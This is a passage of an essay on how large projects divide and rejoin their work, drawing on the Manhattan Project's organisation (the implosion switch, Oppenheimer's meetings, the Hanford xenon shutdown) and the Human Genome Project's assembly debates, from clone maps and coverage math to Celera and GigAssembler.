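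Traces of light elements in plutonium produce stray neutrons, so the laboratory could reduce the danger by asking the chemists for purer plutonium or the ordnance engineers for a faster gun. But a gun's weight increases with the square of its muzzle velocity, as Hawkins explains, and this one had to fit in an aircraft. The chemists therefore took on much of the burden, and had to keep some impurities to a few parts per million.

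In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from the reactor at Oak Ridge. Lenfle writes that its atoms were splitting spontaneously, releasing neutrons, at five times the rate of earlier samples from a cyclotron in Berkeley. The cause was plutonium 240, a slightly heavier form of the element. Chemists could not remove it because it behaves chemically like the rest of the plutonium. According to Gosling, the project's leaders stopped work on the plutonium gun on 17 July. They still had a gun design that would work with uranium, but Oak Ridge could not yet supply enough enriched uranium. Hanford was expected to supply plutonium, but they no longer had a bomb that could use it.

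The alternative was implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it until a chain reaction starts. This happens much faster than in a gun, so a stray neutron has less time to start the reaction too early. The laboratory had treated implosion as a backup until October 1943, when its leaders decided to put more effort into it. Hawkins writes that the change was slow because the ordnance engineers had organised their work around the gun. Still, by April 1944 the laboratory had greatly expanded its facilities for implosion. When the plutonium gun failed, Oppenheimer could build on this work, and he redeployed the laboratory in about two weeks.

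According to OSTI, Oppenheimer put Robert Bacher, who had led experimental physics, in charge of a new G Division (for "gadget") to design the implosion bomb, and the chemist George Kistiakowsky in charge of a new X Division for its explosives. Parsons kept the rest of ordnance, including the uranium gun and the design of the final weapon. The theorists, the chemists and the remaining experimental physicists came to see themselves as serving the implosion program, and the theoretical division assigned its groups to advise particular groups of experimenters. The original divisions had grouped people largely by training, whereas G and X Divisions each brought together whoever could help with its part of the implosion bomb.

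The new way of dividing the work needed more coordination than the old one. G and X Divisions worked on the same problem and had to share equipment and sometimes people. When Parsons's division wanted to simplify a part so a factory could make it, it had to ask both G and X whether the part would still do what they needed. Oppenheimer added committees for detonators, for scheduling and for the weapon as a whole.

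The change also affected the chemists, who had done nothing wrong. They had almost reached their purity goals when the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun, and implosion did not need plutonium that pure. A discovery elsewhere can change what a project needs from a subtask, even when the subtask has a clear test and the workers are about to pass it.

### Carrying knowledge between specialists

In the summer of 1942, before Los Alamos existed, the physicist John Manley travelled between research groups at universities and institutes across the country and reported back to Oppenheimer in Berkeley. Manley, Oppenheimer, Compton and Conant soon decided that this arrangement was inadequate and recommended moving the research to a single site. According to Hawkins, the scientists had to accept isolation there in order to discuss their work freely. They could talk openly inside the fence because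 the army tightly controlled what went out.

Inside Los Alamos, Oppenheimer relied on three regular meetings. The Governing Board, made up of the division leaders and senior administrators, decided policy. It used the latest nuclear measurements to set specifications for ordnance and chemistry, and the results from ordnance to tell the metallurgists what to make. In its first eight months, it also spent perhaps two-thirds of its time on housing, salaries and other domestic matters. The Coordinating Council brought in the leaders of the smaller groups, who mostly listened to reports and told the management what their staff thought. The weekly colloquium was for the scientific staff.

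Admission to the colloquium was a compromise. After Oppenheimer reviewed the whole program at the first meeting, Groves told him he was disturbed. The laboratory then limited the colloquium to people with a scientific degree or equivalent training, required someone to vouch for each of them, and restricted discussion of other sites. Thorpe and Shapin point out that these rules shut out most civilian technicians and most of the Special Engineer Detachment, the army unit that supplied Feynman's punched-card operators. By May 1945 the detachment made up about half of the laboratory's workforce of just over 2,200, so the well-known openness of Los Alamos probably did not extend to about half its workers.

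The colloquium may have helped morale more than the technical work, even among those admitted to it. Hawkins thought it was the hardest of the meetings to justify on technical grounds, and that its main use was to sustain "the sense of common effort and responsibility". Speakers sometimes left out numbers that would have been valuable to an enemy.

By late 1943 the staff had trouble keeping up with one another's work, even where no rule prevented it. Oppenheimer had originally guessed that as few as six scientists, with several hundred people to support them, might be enough. About 3,500 people lived at Los Alamos by the end of 1943, and about 8,750 by June 1945. In November 1943 Oppenheimer told the Governing Board that the laboratory had become so complicated that relations between its divisions were now a problem. A Liaison Committee started work that month on communication with the project's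 other sites, and within two months it was also discussing "internal liaison". The laboratory existed largely because Manley could not carry knowledge between all the scattered groups, and its own groups were now losing track of one another's work in much the same way. Security had little to do with this. Each group had its own specialised work, and as the number of groups grew, each had more of the others to follow.

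Meetings also could not pass on knowledge that nobody at the laboratory had. Implosion depends on how solid materials flow under enormous pressure, and most of the physicists at Los Alamos had spent their careers studying atomic nuclei. Hawkins writes that their work on the flow was too formal and mathematical, and that most of the simple physical explanations they needed came from discussions with a British consultant, Geoffrey Taylor. Taylor taught them, for example, that when a light material pushes a heavy one, the boundary between them is unstable. This mattered because the implosion bomb had to squeeze the plutonium evenly from all sides.

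### Settling conflicts

One early conflict was over whether the scientists should join the army. Groves wanted the senior ones to become officers, and Oppenheimer agreed so readily that he took the army physical examination. Bacher and another physicist, Isidor Rabi, told him that they would not come on those terms, because they believed scientists must be free to criticise people who outrank them. Oppenheimer failed to change their minds, and warned Conant that many others might stay away too.

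In February 1943, the *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (Groves and Conant, 1943) offered a compromise. The laboratory would be civilian at first, and its scientists and engineers would become officers when the dangerous work on weapons began, no earlier than January 1944. Bacher accepted his job with a letter of resignation that would take effect on the day the army took over, which it never did. The compromise worked partly because it put off making the staff officers, and by the time the weapons work started nobody insisted on it.

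The letter also defined who answered to whom. Oppenheimer was responsible for the scientific work and for secrecy among the civilians. A commanding officer was responsible for the soldiers, the living conditions and the fence. Both reported to Groves, who had to decide when they could not agree. But Groves could be overruled in practice. At one point he wanted to put junior officers in charge of the soldiers who worked with explosives. Kistiakowsky told Oppenheimer that the officers would know no more than some of the soldiers under them, and that divided authority would slow the work. Thorpe and Shapin conclude that his opposition apparently decided the matter.

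With the scientists, Oppenheimer mostly listened. Hawkins recalled that when a disagreement began at the Governing Board, Oppenheimer would wait and then sum up in a way that made it disappear. Rabi, however, thought Oppenheimer was indecisive and likely to give in to a group, and said that Groves provided the backbone.

A good summary was not enough to settle some conflicts. By early 1945 the people working on implosion had to stop improving their designs and meet a schedule, and Parsons wanted a committee of "ruthless, brutal people" to force them to. In March Oppenheimer set up a committee under the physicist Samuel Allison, called the Cowpuncher Committee because it would "ride herd on" the program. This let other people enforce the unpopular decisions, and Thorpe and Shapin think it helped Oppenheimer keep his reputation for leading by consent.

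A letter from October 1944 gives one example of how Oppenheimer mediated between the scientists and the military. He sent General Groves a report by Captain Parsons, who had complained about the scientists. Oppenheimer (1944) endorsed the report's general intent but added that Parsons had somewhat misjudged the scientists. He conceded that a few of them would "abandon any problem that appears to be soluble".

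### What Oppenheimer knew

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, recalled that Oppenheimer "knew and understood everything that went on in the laboratory", including the chemistry and the machine shop. Edward Teller said that Oppenheimer knew in detail what was happening in every part of the laboratory and knew several hundred of its people intimately. The metallurgist Cyril Smith said that five minutes of conversation with Oppenheimer were enough to put a problem in perspective. The physicist Victor Weisskopf thought Oppenheimer had something like extrasensory perception, because he always turned up where something exciting was happening.

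Thorpe and Shapin collected these recollections and many others. Almost all date from after the war, because security rules prohibited personal journals and tightly restricted letters. The witnesses knew the bomb had worked. Some spoke around the time of the 1954 hearings at which Oppenheimer lost his security clearance, when his friends were defending his character. Most were physicists, and he had been their spokesman. But Seth Neddermeyer, known as the father of implosion, considered him an intellectual snob, and Segrè, who had found the dangerous tank at Oak Ridge, thought his displays of culture "slightly ridiculous". The historian Thomas Hughes gives more credit to the Army Corps of Engineers and to companies that had managed large technical projects before.

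Thorpe and Shapin nevertheless believe that the recollections broadly reflect what people felt during the war. In their explanation, the scientists were unsure whether they were working at a university, a factory or an army base, which all have different rules about who may question whom. They wanted Los Alamos to be more like a university and needed a director who would stand for that. Oppenheimer was not an obvious candidate. A friend reportedly said that he could not run a hamburger stand. When Allison looked at his early plan for a staff of a hundred and asked where the shipping clerks were, Oppenheimer replied that the laboratory was not going to ship anything. On this account, his charisma was partly the work of colleagues such as Rabi, who coached him, pushed him to stand up to the army, and then treated him as the leader they needed.

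If this is right, the testimony is good evidence of how it felt to be a physicist at Los Alamos, but much weaker evidence of what Oppenheimer knew. He could not have known some important matters in full. The army restricted what Los Alamos could learn about uranium and plutonium production, and the estimates the laboratory received in the summer of 1943 were vague and contradictory. Hawkins writes that the Governing Board considered it impossible to plan on that basis. Oppenheimer did not get permission to visit the plants at Oak Ridge until November 1943.

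The more specific stories about Oppenheimer credit him with understanding the whole project rather than knowing every detail. In one, he listened to metallurgists argue about what kind of container to use for melting plutonium, then summed up the argument so clearly that they could see the answer for themselves. Weisskopf said that Oppenheimer's influence came less from his own ideas than from his constant presence. Bethe, as quoted in *Oppenheimer and Groves*, said that everybody "had the impression" that Oppenheimer cared what each person was doing. Oppenheimer could have given that impression without knowing what each of the thousands of people under him did.

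Weisskopf made a similar point about the Coordinating Council. He said it was good for morale because it gave people "the feeling that you knew what was really going on", and that having this feeling was very important even if it was an illusion. He was probably right about morale, since people work harder and raise more problems when they feel part of the whole. But the feeling can also be dangerous, because someone who believes that the director sees everything has less reason to ask whether anyone is looking after a particular connection. Parsons had warned Groves about that kind of assumption.

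### Groves, Conant and the managers at DuPont

Oppenheimer integrated one laboratory, but Groves had to join its work to that of the factories, and he began with very little information. On 5 October 1942, soon after his appointment, he asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the material needed for a bomb. He expected an error of 25 or 50 per cent, but they told him the estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten. Lenfle quotes his complaint that he was like a caterer who must be ready to serve between ten and a thousand guests.

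Groves could not improve the estimate, so he looked for decisions he could make without it. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 3*, he described visiting a laboratory that was considering five ways to cool a reactor. By the end of the morning he had got the scientists to agree on two, with helium as the strong favourite. They later went back to water. Groves didn't mind having chosen the wrong favourite, because "we had to get our teeth into something". This is his own account, and he may have embellished it, but it shows what an integrator can contribute without being an expert, since he did not need to know which method was best to see that his staff could not develop all five.

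Conant, a chemist, was Groves's scientific adviser. The two men guaranteed Oppenheimer "complete access to the scientific world" through Conant. He also chaired the committee that ran much of the country's other military research, so he could help free scientists from other war work when Los Alamos needed them. Groves could order a factory to change its plans, but he could not judge a scientific proposal as Conant could, and few physicists would have joined the project simply because a general asked them.

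The chemical company DuPont designed and built the reactors at Hanford, and its managers had to combine the physics from Chicago with their own engineering. Crawford Greenewalt, its technical director for the project, chose chemists and engineers he had worked with for years. In *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the chemist Dale Babcock recalls that Greenewalt took him off nylon work to be the link between DuPont and the Chicago physicists. Babcock worried about how to control a reactor, so Enrico Fermi, who had built the first one in Chicago, sat him at the controls and let him run it.

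### The Hanford shutdown

The first Hanford reactor started up in September 1944 and stopped within hours. A reactor keeps running only if each round of fissions leaves enough neutrons to cause the next, after the cooling water, the aluminium tubes and everything else inside have absorbed some. According to Babcock, the Hanford design had only about 2% to spare. Something in the reactor was using up that margin, and the engineers did not know what.

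John Wheeler, a physicist who worked with DuPont, suspected that fission was producing a substance that stopped the reactor. The reactor recovered after being off for a while, so the substance had to decay within hours, and he estimated its half-life at about twelve hours. He picked out three candidates, and three small teams calculated how the reactor would behave if each one absorbed a lot of neutrons. The curve for xenon 135 matched the measurements. As the reactor ran, it produced xenon, which absorbed neutrons until the chain reaction stopped. The xenon then decayed, and the reaction could start again.

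The remedy was to load more uranium, and the reactor had room for it. The physicists had calculated that it needed about 1,500 fuel tubes, but DuPont had built 2,004. *Xenon Poisoning*, part of an official history, says DuPont added the extra tubes over the objections of scientists who thought them too cautious. Bankoff (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, credits the extra tubes to Hood Worthington, the head of DuPont's design work, who added a one-third margin because that was normal practice in chemical engineering. The reactor settled at a steady output with about 1,950 tubes in use.

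Babcock gives a different account. Changes during construction had been reducing the reactor's small margin. Some tubes, for example, had turned out slightly thicker than planned, which put more aluminium inside the reactor, and holes for instruments reduced the margin a little further. On a Saturday afternoon, he and George Graves, Greenewalt's assistant, tried to persuade the manufacturing managers to add tubes. The shielding blocks, which needed a hole for every tube, were about to leave for Hanford. The managers were only half convinced, but they agreed after learning that the change would delay work by about a week. Babcock was unpopular with them for several weeks afterwards. He also says Wheeler had urged him to raise the matter.

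Bankoff and Babcock both worked on the project and looked back on it decades later, and they may have seen different parts of the same decision. The engineers wanted a reserve for whatever went wrong. Neither man says that DuPont added the tubes because it expected xenon.

Wheeler had come close to predicting the fault. Well before the reactor started, he had worried about absorption by fission products, and had calculated that one would need an absorption strength of around 150,000 barns to cause trouble. The strongest absorber physicists knew came to about 50,000, so it seemed unlikely that any fission product would reach that level. Xenon 135 turned out to have about 3.5 million. Nobody had seen the effect in Fermi's first reactor, because it ran at too little power to produce much xenon.

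Wheeler and Babcock looked for signs of such a substance in the more powerful reactor at Oak Ridge. They found nothing, because the operators there had not calibrated their instruments for the periods just after starting up and shutting down, when it would have shown. Babcock had noticed a connection that nobody was responsible for, and he thought he had enough authority to make the operators calibrate properly. He decided not to, because he had to keep working with them and wanted to avoid a quarrel. He later wondered whether that was right.

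Babcock estimated that without the extra tubes, the reactor would have made at most about 100 grams of plutonium a day, at least at first, instead of the planned 250. With them, it discharged its first irradiated fuel on Christmas Day 1944, and Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium on 2 February 1945. Spare capacity protected the project from a fault that even its best physicist had considered unlikely. But the project still needed Wheeler's understanding to identify the fault, and spare fuel tubes would not have helped if the problem had been a leak.

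### Parallel approaches

The project's leaders couldn't foresee which methods would work, so they also tried several at once. In 1942 Conant argued against dropping any of the five ways they were considering to produce material for a bomb. All seemed equally promising, and if they discarded some they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Similarly, they developed plutonium as a backup for uranium 235, and implosion as a backup for the gun.

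Economists at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, later made a general case for this. In a 1959 paper that Lenfle describes, Richard Nelson used the bomb as an example. He argued that early estimates of a design's cost and performance are so unreliable that it can be cheaper to start several designs and drop some as the estimates improve. He thought this made most sense when people know too little to choose with confidence and have no time to try one method after another. RAND's research also suggested that running more than three or four at once adds little.

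Lenfle thinks this account leaves out how the project succeeded. Until mid-1944 the methods competed, as Nelson's theory recommends, and the competition ended in that summer's crisis. The leaders resolved it by adding thermal diffusion, combining the enrichment processes, and moving most of the laboratory onto its backup design. The parallel approaches gave them several unfinished methods to work with, but someone still had to see that a slow way of enriching uranium would be useful as a first step, or that it was time to move people from the gun to implosion.

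The strategy also doesn't suit every large project. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* compares the bomb with Polaris, the US Navy's program to launch nuclear missiles from submarines. Polaris's managers concentrated on controlling the design process, whereas the bomb's leaders explored different solutions at the same time. The paper attributes this difference to the structure of the knowledge each project started with. Most project managers have also lacked the budget to pursue several solutions at once. Groves's policy in October 1942 was that if one method was good and another promising, the project should build both, because time was worth more than money.

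## Assembly by rule: how the Human Genome Project divided and rejoined its work

The leaders of the Manhattan Project often had to work out how its parts would fit together while thousands of people were already making them. The leaders of the Human Genome Project had an easier task in this respect, because overlapping fragments of DNA always join in the same way, the end of one to the beginning of the next, and a computer could do much of the joining by following a rule. But many sequences occur in more than one place in the human genome, and there the rule can join the wrong fragments. Scientists argued for years about how much extra information they would need to prevent these errors.

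### From chromosomes to clones

In the late 1990s a sequencing machine could read about 500 letters of DNA at a time, and the human genome has roughly 3 billion. *Against a Whole-Genome Shotgun* (Green, 1997) describes how several of the larger centres in the public project dealt with this. They began with a map of landmarks, short sequences whose positions on the chromosomes they already knew. They also had libraries of bacteria in which each bacterium carried a random piece of human DNA, usually more than 100,000 letters long. Geneticists call such a piece a *clone*, because the bacterium copies it whenever it divides.

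A centre searched a library for clones that contained landmarks from its region. To find out which clones overlapped, the staff cut each one with enzymes that recognise particular short sequences and compared the lengths of the fragments. They then picked a row of overlapping clones that covered the region.

Next they broke each clone into small random fragments and read about 500 letters from each, a technique known as shotgun sequencing. Software joined the overlapping reads into longer stretches, or *contigs*. Finally, specialists called finishers closed the remaining gaps and corrected errors. Green estimated that mapping and preparing the clones accounted for less than 10% of the cost, the random reads 60 to 70%, and finishing 30 to 40%.

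He thought the great strength of clones was "modularity". The leaders could divide the project among many investigators "without forcing them to interact with each other", and each group could try its own methods. Parnas preferred to divide the indexing program in a similar way, so that a programmer could change how one module worked without disturbing the rest. The centres mainly had to agree on who would cover which region and what counted as finished.

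The method also limited the damage from mistakes, much as Hora the watchmaker loses only the group of parts he is working on when he is interrupted. If someone mislabelled a batch of reads, the error would show up when the software tried to assemble that clone. The staff would still have the fragments and could look for the cause before starting the next clone.

### Standards and cross-checks

In 1997 the project's lead scientists met in Bermuda and agreed that finished sequence should have no gaps and less than one error in 10,000 letters. Green gives two reasons for the error limit. Two copies of the genome differ at about one letter in a thousand, so the sequence needed far fewer errors than that for scientists to use it to study human differences. The protein-coding part of a gene also averages more than a thousand letters, and at the agreed rate only a minority of genes would have an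 error there. The scientists therefore based the standard on how other people would use the sequence.

The centres could check much of their own work cheaply. Software estimated how likely each letter was to be wrong. *Quality assessment of the human genome sequence* (Schmutz, Wheeler and colleagues, 2004) reports that scientists also compared neighbouring clones where they overlapped. A mismatch was not always a mistake, because one clone could come from a person's maternal chromosome and the other from the paternal one. Staff could also use the assembled sequence to predict where an enzyme should cut the clone, then see whether the real fragments had the predicted lengths. This test took no further sequencing and could reveal that the software had left out or misplaced a large piece.

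A centre that checks its own work may miss a mistake it makes repeatedly. By the early 2000s the centres had finished more than 2.8 billion letters, but outsiders had verified fewer than 5 million of them. NHGRI, which funded many of the centres, asked Schmutz and colleagues at Stanford to examine the work of seven. The group took 197 finished clones and broke each one into fresh fragments. They read the fragments until they had covered every letter three or four times on average, then combined the new reads with the old ones. They found less than one wrong letter in 10,000 in 184 of the clones, and no errors in 59 of those.

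Twelve clones had more serious faults, each affecting at least 50 letters in a row. Some arose because two similar stretches had been mistaken for one, and everything between them was left out. All seven centres met the standard for single-letter errors, but the least accurate made about six times as many as the most accurate.

Checking a clone this thoroughly takes perhaps half as many reads as the original work. The Stanford group limited the total effort by sampling little more than 1% of the genome. NHGRI could learn from the sample how reliable each centre's methods were, but not whether a clone outside the sample was right. The sampled clones all dated from February 2001 to July 2002, and Schmutz and colleagues thought that earlier work probably contained more errors.

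Two other large contributors, the Sanger Centre and a partnership that included Stanford, exchanged 38 clones and rebuilt each other's assemblies from the existing reads. They found about one error in 651,000 letters, compared with one in 54,000 in the main study. This cheaper check could not catch errors that only new reads would expose, so the two centres may have been less accurate than the result suggests. Nobody sampled the 6% of the genome that came from many smaller contributors.

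The centres also released their data daily, long before it met the standard. John Sulston of the Sanger Centre and Robert Waterston of Washington University in St Louis had already done something similar while sequencing a small worm. According to *The Bermuda Triangle*, in 1995 they promised to post every human contig longer than 1,000 letters immediately after an initial check. Other scientists could then use a sequence and notice problems while the centre was still working on it.

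### How many gaps to expect

Before a centre started on a clone, it had to decide how many random reads to make. Eric Lander, who later led one of the project's largest centres, and the mathematician Michael Waterman had published a way to estimate this in 1988. Suppose a piece of DNA is G letters long and a machine makes N reads of L letters each, starting at random places. The machine reads NL letters in all, so the average number of times it reads each letter, known as the coverage, is

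c = NL/G

Even when the average is high, chance will leave some places unread. A gap follows a read if no other read starts before that one ends. On average, c reads start in any stretch of L letters, and because they start at random, the probability that none do is e^(−c), where e is about 2.718. Each of the N reads has this chance of being the last one before a gap, so the expected number of gaps is about

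N × e^(−c)

With 500-letter reads and eightfold coverage, a clone of 150,000 letters needs 2,400 reads. Multiplying 2,400 by e^(−8), about 0.000335, gives 0.8 gaps. The same calculation for a genome of 3 billion letters gives 48 million reads and about 16,000 gaps.

| Coverage | Reads per clone | Expected gaps per clone | Expected gaps in the whole genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | 81 | 1,620,000 |
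| 5 | 1,500 | 10 | 202,000 |
| 8 | 2,400 | 0.8 | 16,000 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 0.14 | 2,700 |

Going from fivefold to eightfold coverage takes 900 more reads per clone and removes about nine gaps. Another 600 reads would remove less than one. Eventually, having a finisher close the last gap is cheaper than adding more random reads. Green writes that most centres stopped at sixfold to eightfold coverage.

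Dividing the genome into clones does not reduce the number of these gaps. It takes 20,000 clones of this size to make up 3 billion letters, and at 0.8 gaps per clone the total is again 16,000. But a finisher who finds a gap in a clone knows roughly where it is on the chromosome and still has the fragments to fill it with.

The estimate is optimistic because real reads do not start entirely at random. Some stretches of human DNA survive poorly in bacteria, so they are missing from the library however many reads a centre makes. Software also needs an overlap of a few dozen letters to join two reads reliably. Most importantly, the formula does not account for reads that match but come from different parts of the genome.

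### Why repeats defeat a local rule

The same problem would arise with a song that has three verses, each followed by the same eight-line chorus. Suppose someone cuts many copies of it into three-line strips, starting at random places, and you have to put the song back together by matching the ends of the strips. You can see which strips lead into and out of the chorus, but you can't tell which of the last two verses comes first, because every overlap matches perfectly in either order. You might even decide that there was only one chorus and throw out a verse, which is roughly what happened in some of the faulty clones that the Stanford group found.

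More strips of the same length will not help, because you need information from further away. A strip long enough to hold the whole chorus and a line on either side would settle the order, and so would a page number. It would also help to know that one line from the first verse was about twelve lines above another from the second.

Repeated sequences make up about 54% of the human genome, according to *Recent insights into crosstalk between genetic parasites and their host genome*. Many are short and common, but some extend over hundreds of thousands of letters, and Green notes that recent copies can be more than 99.9% identical. The sequencing machines of the 1990s misread about one letter in a hundred. When two reads almost matched, the mismatch could therefore be a misreading, a difference between two copies of a repeat, or an ordinary difference between the maternal and paternal chromosomes.

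Clones helped with this too. Each clone comes from a single chromosome, which rules out the last explanation, and two copies of a repeat often fall in separate clones. Green estimated that the difficulty grows roughly with the square of the number of repeats in the region being assembled, presumably because any copy can be confused with any other.

### The argument over the map

In the same issue of the journal, Weber and Myers (1997), in *Human Whole-Genome Shotgun Sequencing*, proposed sequencing the genome without mapped clones. Laboratories around the world would break up DNA from the entire genome and read random fragments until they reached tenfold coverage. They would put all the data into a public database, and a few computing groups, or just one, would use it to assemble the genome.

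To deal with repeats, Weber and Myers relied on pairs of reads. If a laboratory reads both ends of a fragment that is 10,000 letters long, it knows that the two reads lie about 10,000 letters apart, even if it has not read the letters between them. A pair can therefore span many repeats. Weber and Myers rejected the expensive clone map, but they still planned to use the existing landmarks to assemble the genome.

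They tested the plan with a computer simulation that placed imaginary reads along an imaginary genome and counted those that software should be able to join, without assembling any sequence. The simulation left about 16,000 gaps, averaging 70 letters each. This matches the earlier estimate for eightfold coverage only by coincidence, because they assumed higher coverage, shorter reads and a genome containing repeats.

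Green objected that this assumed away most of the difficulty. The simulated repeats were short and evenly scattered, whereas real ones cluster and can be very long. He did not think a trial on part of the genome would settle the matter, because the problems get worse as the region grows. Venter and his colleagues had already assembled bacterial genomes from random reads, but these are about a thousand times smaller than the human genome and have very few repeats.

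He also thought that the plan divided the work badly. Any region of the genome would contain reads from every laboratory, so one laboratory's bad data would affect everyone's results. Because all the random reading would come long before assembly and finishing, a large labelling error might go undetected for years. If the assembly then failed, "the entire project would have to be junked".

The daughter planning the dinner faces a similar choice. She can divide it by dish, so that each helper finishes something she can taste, or by kind of work, in which case she may not find out until the evening that the shopper bought the wrong flour for everything. Dividing by kind of work can still be cheaper, and Weber and Myers expected large savings from factories that only produced reads.

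The two sides disagreed about cost. Weber and Myers estimated that the clone method would cost 30 cents per finished letter, or $900 million. They expected their own reads to cost one cent per letter, or $300 million at tenfold coverage, plus $90 million for computing and an unstated sum for filling gaps. Green replied that random reads, at sevenfold coverage, already made up about 70% of the clone method's cost. At tenfold coverage, the reads alone would cost about as much as the entire clone method (70% × 10/7 = 100%).

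Much of this disagreement is about the price of a read. If a finished letter cost 30 cents and 21 cents of that paid for reading it seven times, each reading cost three cents, not one. Weber and Myers thought specialised factories would be far cheaper than the existing centres. Green expected the opposite, because reads from their kind of fragment failed more often and a project that did all its reading early would miss later improvements in the machines.

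*Assembling Puzzles from Preassembled Blocks* (2001), a commentary by a computer scientist in San Diego, fairly assesses Green's argument. Many people thought Green had been proved wrong when Myers and his colleagues assembled the fruit fly genome in 2000. After rereading Green's paper, the commentator found its argument very convincing for the assembly software available in 1997. Green's mistake was failing to anticipate better software, which Myers then helped to write. But the fly was a fairly easy test, since repeats made up only about 3% of the genome that Myers's team assembled.

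### Celera and the public data

In 1998 Craig Venter founded the company Celera Genomics to sequence the human genome by the whole-genome method, and Myers led the work on its assembly software. Venter aimed to finish in three years, four years ahead of the public project. According to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*, he planned to release data every three months and sell access to databases. The public project's leaders responded by asking for more money and making a rough draft their first priority.

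Both groups published their results in February 2001. Celera had read the genome about five times over, half of what Weber and Myers had proposed, and added data that the public centres had posted. Celera's paper, *The sequence of the human genome* (2001), states that the company cut the public sequences into 550-letter segments before combining them with its own reads. In *On the sequencing of the human genome* (2002), Waterston, Lander and Sulston, three leaders of the public project, argued that Celera had therefore not tested the whole-genome method. They objected that the segments were evenly spaced and that each overlapped the next by half its length.

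Random reads sometimes land too far apart and leave gaps. Evenly spaced segments leave none, but spacing them evenly requires already having the assembled sequence. Waterston and colleagues demonstrated the effect of spacing on chromosome 22, which the public project had finished. They cut its sequence into 550-letter segments at twofold coverage, first evenly and then at random, and had a program reassemble them. With even spacing, half of the sequence ended up in contigs of at least 421,000 letters. With random spacing the figure was about 2,000 letters, and even fivefold random coverage gave only 11,000. They concluded that Celera's segments had preserved the public project's assembly.

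Myers, Sutton and colleagues replied in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* (2002) that Celera had cut up 677,708 separate contigs, most of them in no particular order, and not the assembled public genome. Celera had then ordered them with its own 27 million paired reads. Myers, Sutton and colleagues also repeated the chromosome 22 experiment under more realistic conditions. When they required perfect matches, they got very long contigs too. But unfinished sequence contains errors, so Celera's software had to accept matches of 94%. With that setting, half of the sequence lay in contigs of at least 256,000 letters. When they mixed in the rest of the public data, that figure fell to 20,400 for chromosome 22, and it was 6,800 for the entire public data set.

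This answers the claim that Celera had simply reassembled the public genome. But 6,800 letters is about the size of most of the contigs that Celera had cut up, so the segments probably preserved much of the short-range joining that the public centres had done, while the long-range order came mainly from Celera's pairs. Waterston and colleagues had a stronger objection, which was that Celera had not published an assembly of its own data alone, so nobody could tell how well the method would have worked without the public data. They also pointed out that one of Celera's two assemblies first sorted its reads by public clone, and that Celera used this version for all its biological analysis. Myers and colleagues conceded that neither assembly was a completely "pure" application of the method.

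Celera's scientists were proud of the result, and had some reason to be. Half of Celera's sequence lay in ordered groups of contigs more than 3.5 million letters long, compared with 270,000 for the public draft. Celera also checked the public draft against its own paired reads and found an ordering mistake about every 70,000 letters. In 2004 its scientists published *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison*, which describes an assembly they had made in 2001 without the shredded public sequences.

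In December 2002, Powledge's *Shotgun sequencing comes of age* reported that the publicly funded mouse project had used the whole-genome method to produce a better draft than the first human one. The mouse scientists still used a clone map to place and finish their sequence. Better software and paired reads let a group assemble most of a draft without clones, but in 2002 it still needed them for the difficult parts.

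### GigAssembler

The public project's leaders had made assembly harder by deciding to produce a draft, which left many more pieces to join. Under the original plan, each centre would return a clone as one continuous, finished sequence, and neighbouring clones would overlap at known places. A draft clone came back as a set of contigs with gaps between them, often in no known order. Kent and Haussler (2001), in *Assembly of the Working Draft of the Human Genome with GigAssembler*, had about 400,000 contigs from some 30,000 clones, or about 13 per clone.

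Lander telephoned David Haussler, a computer scientist at Santa Cruz, in 1999 and asked him to help find the genes in the sequence. Haussler told the story in *Life, the Universe, and Everything*, an interview with Gitschier (2013). Genes are hard to find in stretches of only a few thousand letters, so he needed the assembled genome first. Two other groups were working on the assembly and, by his account, neither was succeeding. Nobody had asked or funded his team to do it. A colleague designed an elegant program that could not cope with so much data. Jim Kent, a graduate student who had written computer games, then decided to try. He wrote his own program in about four weeks, icing his wrists because he was typing so much, and delivered an assembly on 22 June 2000, four days before President Clinton was due to announce the draft at the White House.

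Kent's program, GigAssembler, first merged contigs that overlapped, then used other evidence to work out the order and direction of the rest. One kind of evidence was messenger RNA, the copy that a cell makes of a gene. If the beginning of the copy matches one contig and its end matches another, the two contigs probably lie near each other, in that order. Paired reads from the ends of the same fragment gave similar clues over other distances. Haussler counted thirteen types of input, many of which contradicted one another.

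Suppose strong evidence puts contig A before B and B before C, but weaker evidence puts C before A. These three orderings cannot all be true. GigAssembler scored the possible joins and made the best-supported ones first, which computer scientists call a greedy approach. To deal with conflicts, it used a standard method to check whether a set of statements about order and distance could all be true. In this example, it would keep the two strong links and reject the weak one.

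Haussler thought that a committee could have argued about the problem for years, and that a team of programmers each solving part of it would also have taken years. He believed it took one person, "a genius with everything in his head". Haussler was Kent's supervisor and co-author, and was looking back on a success, but his explanation is plausible. A programmer who handled only the messenger RNA could not have decided how far to trust it against a pair of reads. One program had to weigh the thirteen kinds of evidence against each other, so whoever wrote its rules for doing so needed to know the weaknesses of them all.

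But a team could write such a program given more time. Celera's software had many authors, solved a harder problem, and produced its first human assembly two days after Kent's. *Barnacle*, a paper on another program for the public data, mentions that the US National Center for Biotechnology Information also wrote one. Kent's success is better evidence that one well-informed person can work quickly than that nobody else could have done the job.

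He also relied heavily on other people's work. *Assembling Puzzles from Preassembled Blocks* compares the genome to a jigsaw puzzle in which the centres had already joined the small pieces into blocks. A block might show a blue eye, which the program could match with a blue eye in another block, but a single piece would be too small to show one. The commentator was surprised that such a simple algorithm worked, and credited the blocks, the software that had made them, and an "army of finishers". GigAssembler also used a clone map that people had corrected by hand. The draft improved as the centres sent better data. In *Working Drafts Produced by GigAssembler*, coverage rises from 70% of the genome with the May 2000 data to 92% with the April 2001 data.

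Kent needed to understand the assembly as a whole, including how a clone map could be wrong and what followed if it disagreed with a pair of reads. He did not need to know what any particular gene did. No one could have kept the positions of 400,000 contigs in their head, so he put his understanding into rules that the computer applied to them.

The program did part of an integrator's work by joining parts and settling conflicts between them, but it could not have noticed that the project lacked a working assembly or asked a centre to send better clones. Kent noticed the lack of an assembly because he was writing software that would need the assembled genome, and he grew more nervous every day that it did not arrive.

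### The people who coordinated the centres

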